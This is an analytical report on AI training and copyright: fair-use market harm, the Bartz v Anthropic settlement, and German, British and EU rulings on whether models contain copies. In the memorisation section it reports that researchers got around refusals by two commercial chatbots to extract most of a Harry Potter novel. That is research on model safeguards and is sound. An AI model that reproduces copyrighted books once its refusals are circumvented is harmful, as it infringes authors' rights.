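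The Justice Department called Chhabria's reasoning on the fourth factor "deeply flawed". According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, it argued that training by itself shows no protected expression to the public and so replaces nothing, and that a later output that resembles no article does not substitute for one just because it is in the same genre.

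EFF attacked the theory in the Mosaic litigation in San Francisco, where authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over their language models. EFF imagined someone using a model trained on millions of works, including one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* romances, to write unrelated romances that Quinn's fans then buy. Quinn would lose money, but EFF argued that she would have no right to stop the books or be paid for them, because she has no claim to the market for dissimilar romances. EFF also cited Naomi Novik, a fantasy novelist who learned to write by writing fan fiction. Her later novels compete with the fantasy books she learned from, and EFF warned that the authors' theory would count that competition against the fan fiction.

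The *Bridgerton* example is a weaker objection than it looks. It shows that Quinn could not sue the writers of the rival romances, but nobody claims she could. The developer, unlike those writers, copied her novel and has to justify the copying. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, makes the same point. It argues that any liability would come from the copying, and that copyright law does not cover competition from works made without copying.

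EFF's better argument is that fair use should not depend on losses that copyright doesn't otherwise protect against, and the Google Books ruling on facts supports it. The ROSS case weighs against it, because Judge Bibas counted competition from ROSS as harm even though ROSS showed nobody the headnotes. But that case involved one company trying to replace one service, so it gives much weaker support for finding harm to every romance novel on sale.

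Novik's case seems a weak reason to reject the theory, since one writer's fan fiction has almost no effect on the market for fantasy and would barely count under the fourth factor. Authors Alliance expressed the general worry better when it told the New York court, "A legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Under such a rule, an online writing school that relied on fair use to copy short passages for its lessons, and trained thousands of competent thriller writers, might be held liable because of their success.

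Sag also objects that dilution is a collective harm, which fits poorly with copyright as an individual right. A flood of AI thrillers hurts every thriller writer, including those whose books no developer copied, and no single author's book contributed much to it. He leaves room for what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" in appropriate cases. A model built to imitate one novelist would be a plausible example.

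### The study that OpenAI had struck out

Chhabria said he would want to know whether AI-generated books compete with human-written ones, how that affects sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow. He also asked how the threat to the plaintiffs' books compares with the threat those books would face if developers could not copy them. That is the hardest question, because answering it means separating the harm of training on somebody's work from the harm of having capable AI at all.

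Chakrabarty and colleagues addressed the first three in July 2026. They sampled 14,419 self-published genre novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 and obtained the full text of each. They ran every chapter through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the results to daily sales. Books in which Pangram flagged more than 25 per cent of the text counted as having substantial AI text. These are the shares over each book's launch period, which covers pre-orders and about three months on sale:

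| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

AI books sold worse than human ones on average, but they still competed with them for sales. Books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about a fifth of all copies sold in the second quarter of 2026, and one took in $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Of 385 pen names that kept publishing such books, 287 released more titles a month than before.

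The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This does not by itself show that AI caused the loss of income, because the average would probably have fallen anyway. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was a new release, while later quarters also include books past their best months of sales.

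Comparing launch periods avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres, even for novels with no detected AI text. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it rose 35 per cent. AI writing had reached that genre last and was least common there. This pattern is consistent with AI books diluting the market, but also with a fashion for fantasy or with more human competition, since most of the new books had no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons "associational" and do not claim to have proved a cause.

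The study is less useful to the plaintiffs than its title suggests. The class suing OpenAI includes Baldacci, John Grisham and George R. R. Martin, who use established publishers rather than Amazon's self-publishing service. The fourth factor concerns the market for the work that the developer copied, and many of the novels in the sample probably came out too late for the early models to have trained on them. Their authors' losses may therefore not be relevant, even if they are real. The study also does not address Chhabria's last question, because it cannot show how many AI novels there would be if developers had trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books.

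The New York court never considered any of this. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Sidney Stein to exclude the paper, along with a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the plaintiffs' experts. The companies said that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study and that Tuhin Chakrabarty, its lead author and an expert for the plaintiffs, had not disclosed the conflict. Chakrabarty denies any conflict, according to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026). The plaintiffs and the researchers also denied the funding claim in sworn declarations.

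On 2 October the plaintiffs nevertheless gave notice that they would no longer rely on the paper. Four days later Stein granted the motion "without opposition" in a single paragraph (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). He made no finding about who paid for the study or whether its numbers were right. According to the paper, the sales data came from one of the five biggest publishers, which it does not name. The paper includes statements on AI use and ethics, but none on funding.

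Stein's order covers only the authors' class cases and does not affect their other evidence of market harm. They can still argue, as the Authors Guild puts it, that "a torrent of AI-generated books" threatens to replace human work. But Sag and Authors Alliance both argue that courts should not count dilution as market harm. If Stein agrees, evidence of dilution won't help the authors, however strong it is.

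### Blind readings, freelance work and stock images

An earlier experiment comes closer to linking training with harm. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers with graduate training to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same, and 159 readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

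Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from ordinary instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained the finished model further) on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and by a smaller one for quality. The median cost was $81 per author.

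Because only the extra training changed, the experiment shows that copying a particular author's books can produce a better imitation of that author. This is the closest anyone has come to answering Chhabria's last question, though only for one kind of training. The experiment also helps the developers of general models a little, because experts preferred the human writers to the ordinary versions, which were trained on huge collections of text. And a preference for a 450-word passage does not show that a reader would buy a novel.

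Studies of freelance work measure lost income more directly. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on the website Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less than others. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied nearly 1.4 million job advertisements on a large freelancing site. Advertisements for jobs that AI could easily do, mainly writing and programming, fell 21 per cent relative to more manual work after ChatGPT appeared, and advertisements for image creation fell 17 per cent after the release of image generators. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though members who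 had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

When artists talk about livelihoods, they mean lost commissions, which fit the fourth fair use factor badly because a judge has to consider the market for the copied works. If a client asks an image generator for a fox in a raincoat instead of hiring an illustrator, the illustrator loses a commission, but the forty drawings that the developer copied may be worth as much as before.

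Market harm is easier to show in stock photography, because a photographer sells the same picture many times and the copied work itself loses sales. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that had begun to accept AI pictures. They found that the market as a whole grew while AI images crowded out images made without AI, so buyers gained and many human sellers lost. Even here, a photographer would have to show that the sales went to AI images because of unlicensed training. Lost sales alone would not prove this, because photographers can also lose sales to generators such as Firefly, which Adobe trained largely on its own licensed stock library.

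## Pirated copies and the 1.5 billion dollar settlement

Andrea Bartz and the other authors who sued Anthropic lost their argument about competing books, and Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on their work was fair use. Their case still led to the largest copyright recovery in American history because of a simpler claim, that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them.

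### Why the library was a separate question

According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022. It could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Staff later grew wary of training on pirated books but kept the files. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand.

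Anthropic argued that every copy was a step towards training, so fair use covered them all. Alsup disagreed because the company never trained on some of the files and kept others after deciding not to train on them again. He concluded that Anthropic had built a general research library, of the kind that universities and companies ordinarily buy books to create. Each pirated file replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought, which plainly harmed the authors' market. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that nobody can take any textbook by claiming a research purpose, since that "would destroy the academic publishing market".

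Alsup reached a different conclusion about the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. He excused the scanning because each digital file replaced a paper copy, which the company destroyed, and nobody outside the company received the files.

Judge Alsup also doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the file for training and deleted it at once, though his decision did not depend on this point. Judge Chhabria took a more lenient view two days later. Meta had also used pirate libraries, but *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that he treated the downloading as a step towards a transformative purpose. A developer that pirated a book, trained on it and deleted the file would therefore probably lose before Alsup but might well win before Chhabria.

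Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated copies, but he could not find the company liable because the authors had not asked for summary judgment themselves. He ordered a trial on the copies and the damages, and warned that buying a book later would not excuse having stolen it, though it might reduce the award.

### The arithmetic of a trial

Alsup then let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the roughly 500,000 qualifying books. Because statutory damages apply to each work, expanding the case from a handful of books to the full class exposed the company to damages that could have bankrupted it.

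| Award per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $375 million |
| $3,000 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $75 billion |

According to Alsup's order, Anthropic's annual revenue was over $1 billion. Even the minimum award would have been more than a third of that sum, and the ordinary maximum fifteen times it. A one-in-ten chance of the $15 billion award, or a one-in-fifty chance of the $75 billion one, amounts to an expected loss of $1.5 billion. Evidence such as Amodei's remark about the "slog" made a finding of wilfulness a serious risk.

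Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the class ruling, complaining that the ruling put "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The complaint has some force, because one pirated copy of a novel costs its author a royalty of a few dollars at most, while statutory damages are far larger and apply to each book. But Congress created statutory damages for infringements whose cost is hard to prove, and Anthropic chose how many books to download.

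The authors had reasons to settle too. If the appeals court had broken up the class, most of them could not have afforded to sue alone. Juries rarely award the maximum when there are many works. Anthropic would almost certainly have appealed a large verdict, delaying payment for years, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). A judge might also have cut a multibillion-dollar award on due process grounds. The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, while Anthropic's request for review was still pending.

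### What the agreement paid for

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers a book only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi, and it appears on an agreed list of works.
- It has an ISBN, the standard book number, or Amazon's equivalent.
- Its owner registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration also came before 10 August 2022, the agreed download date, or within three months of publication.

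The final list had 482,460 works, drawn from more than seven million downloaded files. Duplicates explain some of the difference, but the Authors Guild also points to foreign editions and to books that publishers registered too late or not at all. Alsup had required registration so that every member of the class could claim statutory damages and rely on a certificate that the law presumes valid. The book numbers and catalogues that came with the two libraries made it possible to match files to owners. Books3 came without a separate catalogue, and the class does not include it.

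Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments ending in September 2027, or earlier if it raised enough new capital. None of the money goes back to the company if owners fail to claim it. After lawyers' fees and other costs, each claimed work should bring in about $3,127, by a calculation that Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces. (Writer Beware is a blog that warns authors about bad deals in publishing.)

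By default, the author and publisher each receive half of the payment for a book, except for educational books, where their contracts decide the split. An author who has recovered the publishing rights receives the full payment. Many authors resented the split. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. One writer complained of losing the payment on three books because a publisher had failed to register them, while the same publisher took half the money for two others. Macmillan has promised to compensate authors itself if they lost payments this way, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

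In return, owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, storage and training involving the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over what Claude produces and over later conduct. The agreement is expressly not a licence to train, so Anthropic gained no right to use the books in future. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them.

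The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. Anthropic said it had not used any part of LibGen or PiLiMi to train a language model it released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both collections, but both accounts can be true if it never released those models commercially. On Anthropic's account, then, the $1.5 billion pays for downloading and storing the files, and no publicly released version of Claude was trained on them.

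### Objections, opt-outs and approval

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, held a hearing on 14 May 2026 and put off her decision. Objectors had called the payments a "pittance" and the lawyers' fees far too high, as Ars Technica's *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026) reports. She approved the settlement on 20 July and explained her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

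She overruled every objection. Some objectors wanted more money, and she answered that $3,000 was four times the usual minimum and that a loss at trial would have left the class with nothing. Others asked for a licensing scheme, credit to sources in Claude's answers, or the deletion of its models, which together come close to what artists' campaigns demand. She held that the settlement could not provide these. She also ruled that authors whose books were missing from the list had no standing to object, because they had given up nothing and could still sue.

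That is true, but it may not help them much. Without statutory damages, the owner of an unregistered book would be suing over a single pirated e-book, and the provable loss may be little more than the cover price.

The objectors did better on fees. The class lawyers first asked for $300 million and then $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million. Most owners seem to have been content with the terms, or at least willing to take the money. By April 2026 they had filed claims for 91.3 per cent of the listed works, and the owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out by the deadline.

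About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued Anthropic and other AI companies, seeking individual awards from a jury. Even if the owners of all 1,802 works sued and won the maximum, Anthropic would owe about $270 million, a large sum that would not threaten its survival. These plaintiffs may receive far more per book than the class did, but they have much less power to force a settlement.

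The class lawyers said payments were not due to start before the end of 2026, with roughly 70 per cent in a first stage and the rest later (Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic*). Two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, but under the agreement an appeal solely about fees does not delay payment. A class member's appeal of 31 August could delay it, because that appeal also challenges the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Writer Beware reported in September that the class member's appeal had been filed in the wrong form and that a corrected version might cause a long delay.

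### Torrents and songbooks

The settlement binds only Anthropic and the class, and no other court has to follow Alsup's ruling on the library. Other copyright owners can still use the same kind of evidence, and some have looked for a version of the claim that would survive even if a judge excused the downloading.

One candidate is distribution. Companies usually copy pirate libraries by torrenting, a method of file sharing in which each user downloads pieces of a file from others and normally uploads pieces in return. The authors suing Meta say it therefore gave copies of their books to strangers, infringing a different exclusive right from the right to copy. Neither side asked for summary judgment on this claim, so Chhabria's ruling for Meta did not resolve it, and it was still undecided when Baker Botts reviewed the case in early 2026.

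The claim avoids the strongest part of Meta's defence, because sending pieces of a novel to other people does nothing to train Llama. Meta could answer that the uploading was an incidental part of a download that Chhabria has already excused. The authors also have more to prove than the class in *Bartz* did, because a file on a company's server shows that the company copied the book, but only network records or expert evidence can show that it sent the book to anyone else.

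Music publishers made both kinds of claim in their second suit against Anthropic, filed on 28 January 2026. It concerns sheet music and songbooks that they say Anthropic took from pirate libraries. Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* puts the demand at $3 billion, which is the $150,000 maximum for each of 20,000 songs. The publishers' first suit, over the lyrics to 499 songs, could yield at most about $75 million on the same basis, so the evidence of piracy let them ask for forty times as much. Law360 reported that a judge dismissed the second suit's lyric infringement claims on 4 November 2026, with permission to amend.

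### Whom the payment missed

Visual artists got very little out of *Bartz*, because a photograph or drawing on a website has no ISBN, its maker has often not registered it, and a developer usually collects it from the open web. If the illustrator's forty fox drawings had appeared in a registered picture book that Anthropic took from LibGen, the illustrator would have shared a single payment of about $3,100 with the publisher. An illustrator who drew the book for a flat fee would probably have received nothing, since the Authors Guild says that translators paid a lump sum don't qualify. Writers of short stories in anthologies mostly don't qualify either, because the publisher's registration usually covers the collection and not the stories in it.

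Anthropic paid because it had taken identifiable files from a source with no right to supply them, and because owners could prove it from the company's own records. The settlement was not based on the complaints that artists make most often. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed nothing if it had bought and scanned a second-hand copy of each book. At $10 a copy, the 482,460 books would have cost less than $5 million, and authors earn no royalty on second-hand sales.

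The Authors Guild argues that the settlement will encourage licensing, since companies now know that piracy is expensive. The settlement does give them a strong reason to stop downloading from LibGen. But for any book on sale second-hand, buying a copy is cheaper than negotiating a licence, and Turvey had already chosen to buy books rather than license them in 2024, before any author had sued.

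## Whether a model contains copies: rulings in Germany, Britain and the EU

The *Bartz* settlement concerned files on a company's servers and was governed by American law. Courts in Germany, Britain and the European Union have no general fair use defence to apply, and their cases have instead depended on whether a finished model contains copies of the works it trained on and where the developer did the copying. If a model contains copies, copying its weights can infringe even in a country where no training took place. The place of copying matters because a country's copyright law generally covers only what people do inside its borders.

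### Nine German songs

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. They include "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics (Klos, 2025), so the parties argued about whether its models had memorised them.

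GEMA showed that ChatGPT produced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judges compared the answers with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and intricate. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set, and that users were responsible for any copying in the answers.

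On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that lyrics fixed in a model's weights are reproductions, even if they exist there only as probabilities. EU law lets authors control reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court found it enough that people could retrieve the lyrics with technical help. Music on a compact disc also needs a player to be heard. The court treated the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as further reproductions and held OpenAI responsible for them.

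The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to give GEMA information about its use of the lyrics, and to pay damages. It rejected one claim, which resembled the complaint artists make about credit. GEMA had argued that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights because it sometimes garbled their lyrics and still attributed them to the songwriters.

The court also held that the EU's text and data mining exception covered the copies made to assemble the training data but not the training of the model itself, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) reports that the judges saw no need to ask the EU Court of Justice about this. An appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

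*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, argues that the court treated statistical patterns as if they were fixed copies. It says the court found infringement in the mere possibility of reconstructing a work, and that this undermines the mining exception. The criticism seems weak for these nine songs, because GEMA showed that the models did produce the lyrics, which suggests they were stored in some form. It would be stronger if a court applied the ruling to a text that researchers could extract only after thousands of attempts.

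### What was left of Getty's case

Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence the training took place in Britain, so it abandoned the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped its claim over the model's outputs. The court therefore never decided whether training on unlicensed photographs breaks British law. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later had wording added to her order to make this clear, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

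Getty was left with secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies, whoever made them. Under British law, a defendant infringes by importing, possessing in the course of business or distributing an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Parliament wrote the rule with goods such as cheap foreign printings in mind, and Getty applied it to model weights. As Adde describes the argument, making the weights in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright, so Stability was importing infringing copies when it offered the model there.

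The judge accepted that something intangible could be an "article" but rejected the rest of Getty's argument. In her view, an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, considers her finding that the trained models did not store copies of Getty's images central to the decision. Training on the photographs had altered the models' weights, but the weights had never contained the photographs. Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim, which the London law firm Slaughter and May called "a sliver of success", over generated pictures that carried versions of its watermarks.

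Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. Smith said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software more generally. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. Even a win for Getty would leave major questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests, because the appeal does not include the training claim that Getty withdrew.

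Getty has the stronger argument on one point. The statutory test is whether making the article in Britain would have infringed copyright, and training a model involves copying files. But the import rule exists because a pirated paperback printed abroad brings the stolen text into the country. If Getty is right, an article could be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it contained no trace of the work. A court could then treat a computer program as an infringing copy because its programmers had photocopied a manual while writing the program.

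### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice arose from a summary of a news article by Google's chatbot Gemini. The article, published on a Hungarian website on 21 July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the summary included details that were not in the article, describing a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and objections from critics.

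The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest. It relies on a right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications, and doesn't claim copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice. Two are about whether training a language model on press articles counts as reproduction and whether the mining exception permits it. The other two are about the chatbot's answers.

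AI companies and publishers across Europe care about the training questions, but their connection to the case is weak. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called it "spurious at best". At the hearing on 10 March 2026, one judge asked whether Google acknowledged a risk of memorisation. Google's lawyer conceded that nobody can rule it out completely with a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced these articles, as Hong reported for Courthouse News.

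Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose proposed answers the judges may reject, gave his opinion on 3 November. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it. He advises the Court not to answer the training questions, because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

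He gave his views on training anyway, "for the sake of completeness". He concluded that training reproduces works, but thought the mining exception generally permits this. Developers must still respect owners who opt out, and they may not train on obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, as *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), a paper funded by Google, argues instead that training encodes patterns and copies nothing.

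The opinion went against Google only on the chatbot's answers, though Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) described it as a defeat for the company. Szpunar advised that Gemini may freely repeat facts from an article, but can infringe the publishers' right if it gets around a paywall or another effective block to reach the article. It can also infringe if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user no longer needs to read the original. Szpunar doubted that the dolphin summary met this test. Gemini's mistakes, including an invented swimming pool, therefore seem to have helped Google, since a faithful summary would have been closer to infringement.

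The Court had not ruled by late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Its ruling will bind national courts, including the one hearing OpenAI's appeal in Munich. That matters because Szpunar's view of the mining exception looks more generous to developers than the Munich judges' view. But if the Court follows him on admissibility, it will not rule on training, and the Munich appeal judges will have to interpret the exception themselves or refer a new question to it.

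### How much of a book a model can hold

Judges in Munich and London reached opposite results about what is inside a model. Researchers can measure this, at least for text.

Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic also used. They split each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

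They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above one half. To pass this test, a model has to give the correct next token an average probability of about 98.6 per cent over fifty tokens. A model that was good at predicting text but had never seen the book would have almost no chance of doing so.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the test for about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the figure was 0.13 per cent. Kadrey's book is much more typical, as even the largest models had memorised little of most books. In the Meta lawsuit, experts likewise could extract only short fragments of the plaintiffs' books. But when the researchers gave Llama only the first line of the Harry Potter novel and followed its most likely continuations, it produced nearly the whole book, with small differences.

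The file-size argument that Public Knowledge made about image models doesn't rule this out. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and the text of the novel takes up less than half a megabyte, so a few hundred famous books would fit easily.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial chatbots, whose weights are secret and whose makers try to block long quotations. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the four models refused until the researchers found a way around their safeguards. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel the models reproduced in long, nearly identical stretches.

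| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to go on |

These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers mostly chose books that Cooper and colleagues had already found to be heavily memorised, and few books are as widely copied and quoted online as Harry Potter. All four models date from early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The low figure for GPT-4.1 may reflect its safeguards more than its weights, because a model that refuses to recite a book may still have memorised it.

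### Testing the two rulings

The research supports the factual part of the Munich ruling. Cooper and colleagues point out that extracting a passage from a model makes a new copy and also shows that the model had memorised it. A model is also likely to memorise GEMA's songs because they are short and popular, and many websites repeat them.

The Munich court didn't need to settle how much memorisation makes a copy, because nearly complete lyrics in answer to a plain question make an easy case. A novel could be harder. Given the preceding words, a model might reproduce each of 42 per cent of the passages more than half the time, and others only once in a thousand attempts. A judge could require that an ordinary user be able to get the text without unusual effort. But a developer could then make an infringing model lawful by adding a filter, without changing the weights. If anyone can download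 the weights, whoever runs the model can remove the filter.

The London ruling is less accurate as a general description of AI models, though Smith may well have been right on the evidence she had. The near-copies in the research that the *Andersen* plaintiffs cited show that an image model can hold some pictures. Nobody showed that any of those pictures belonged to Getty, and Getty argued that it didn't need to show this. Under Smith's test, an infringing copy must contain the work, so another owner who proved that a model had memorised particular photographs would still have a good claim over importing it.

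The two courts may therefore disagree less about law than their results suggest. The Munich court had proof that nine texts were in the weights, while the London court had no such proof for any photograph. The difference hardly matters for most creators, because a rule about copies in the weights mostly helps people whose work is already widely reproduced. The illustrator with the fox would probably lose this claim in either city.

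### Training somewhere else

Suppose the illustrator lives in Leeds and British law plainly forbids commercial training without a licence. A London company downloads the fox drawings to rented computers in Virginia, trains its model there and sells it to British customers. The company has made no training copies in Britain. The model's weights hold no recoverable copy of the fox, so on Smith's reading importing them does not infringe copyright, and the model's outputs show different foxes. The company has therefore not broken British law, despite the ban, and the illustrator would have to sue in the United States, where the company can plead fair use. Roughly the same thing happened to Getty, which has also sued Stability in California.

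A strict national rule may then do little more than move training abroad. It could still bind universities and small firms that can't easily work in other countries, while barely affecting the largest companies, which already operate in many. Claimants also have a practical problem, because an illustrator doesn't know where a company trained its model.

If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading, importing the weights would be unlawful even if they contained no copies. That would close much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because a company could keep the weights on foreign servers and sell British customers access through a website. It is at least doubtful that this counts as importing or distributing an article in Britain.

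The Munich order has a similar limit. It forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or to store them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI could comply with the storage part by running the models elsewhere. The rest would be harder to avoid, because German law applies to what the chatbot shows people in Germany.

Copyright owners may gain more from rules that apply where the users are. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* discusses an EU case about Anne Frank's manuscripts, which are out of copyright in some member states but not in others. An Advocate General suggested that putting a work online counts as communicating it to the public in a country if people there can reach it, even if the site isn't aimed at them. The IPKat argued that this test could make enforcement easier against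 models trained outside the EU. But it would help most when outputs contain protected expression, and would do little about training that leaves no trace in outputs.

At the *Like Company* hearing, Szpunar asked questions that seemed to connect training abroad with the answers a chatbot gives in Europe. Andres Guadamuz, a law lecturer at the University of Sussex, calls them "particularly problematic" in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026), which considers how the same training could be lawful in one country and infringing in another. His objection has merit, because if every country applied its own copyright law to training anywhere, a developer would have to satisfy the strictest law before releasing a model, and American rulings on fair use would count for little outside the United States.

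Legislators can avoid some of this by regulating the sale of models instead of the copying. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for respecting owners' opt-outs, and its preamble says this applies wherever the training took place. The preamble isn't binding by itself. A regulator enforces the duty, so an illustrator can't sue under it. A company can also avoid the duty by keeping its model out of Europe. European users would then lose access to the model, but this is a much harder choice for a developer than renting computers in Virginia for the training.

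## Opt-in and opt-out rules, and the British reversal

The AI Act's duty to respect owners' objections rests on an opt-out rule that EU legislators adopted in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. That rule lets anyone copy works for automated analysis unless the owner objects. Under an opt-in rule, which is how copyright ordinarily works, nobody may use a work until its owner agrees. The two rules differ only for owners who have said nothing, and in a collection of two billion pictures that is nearly all of them.

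### Who has to find whom

Under an opt-in rule, the developer has to find the owner of each picture. If a clerk needs five minutes to trace one owner and send a request, two billion pictures would take about 167 million hours, or more than 80,000 years of full-time work. Companies would instead buy pictures in bulk from stock libraries, add some that are out of copyright, and leave out the fox in the raincoat without contacting the illustrator.

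Under an opt-out rule, the illustrator has to learn that companies collect pictures for training, work out what kind of objection their software recognises, and attach one everywhere the drawings appear. If a million illustrators each spent a day on this, that would take about eight million hours, a twentieth of the clerk's total. The best argument for opt-out is that it sorts willing owners from unwilling ones with much less work. But the illustrators do that work while the developer benefits, and the rule treats an illustrator who never hears of it as willing.

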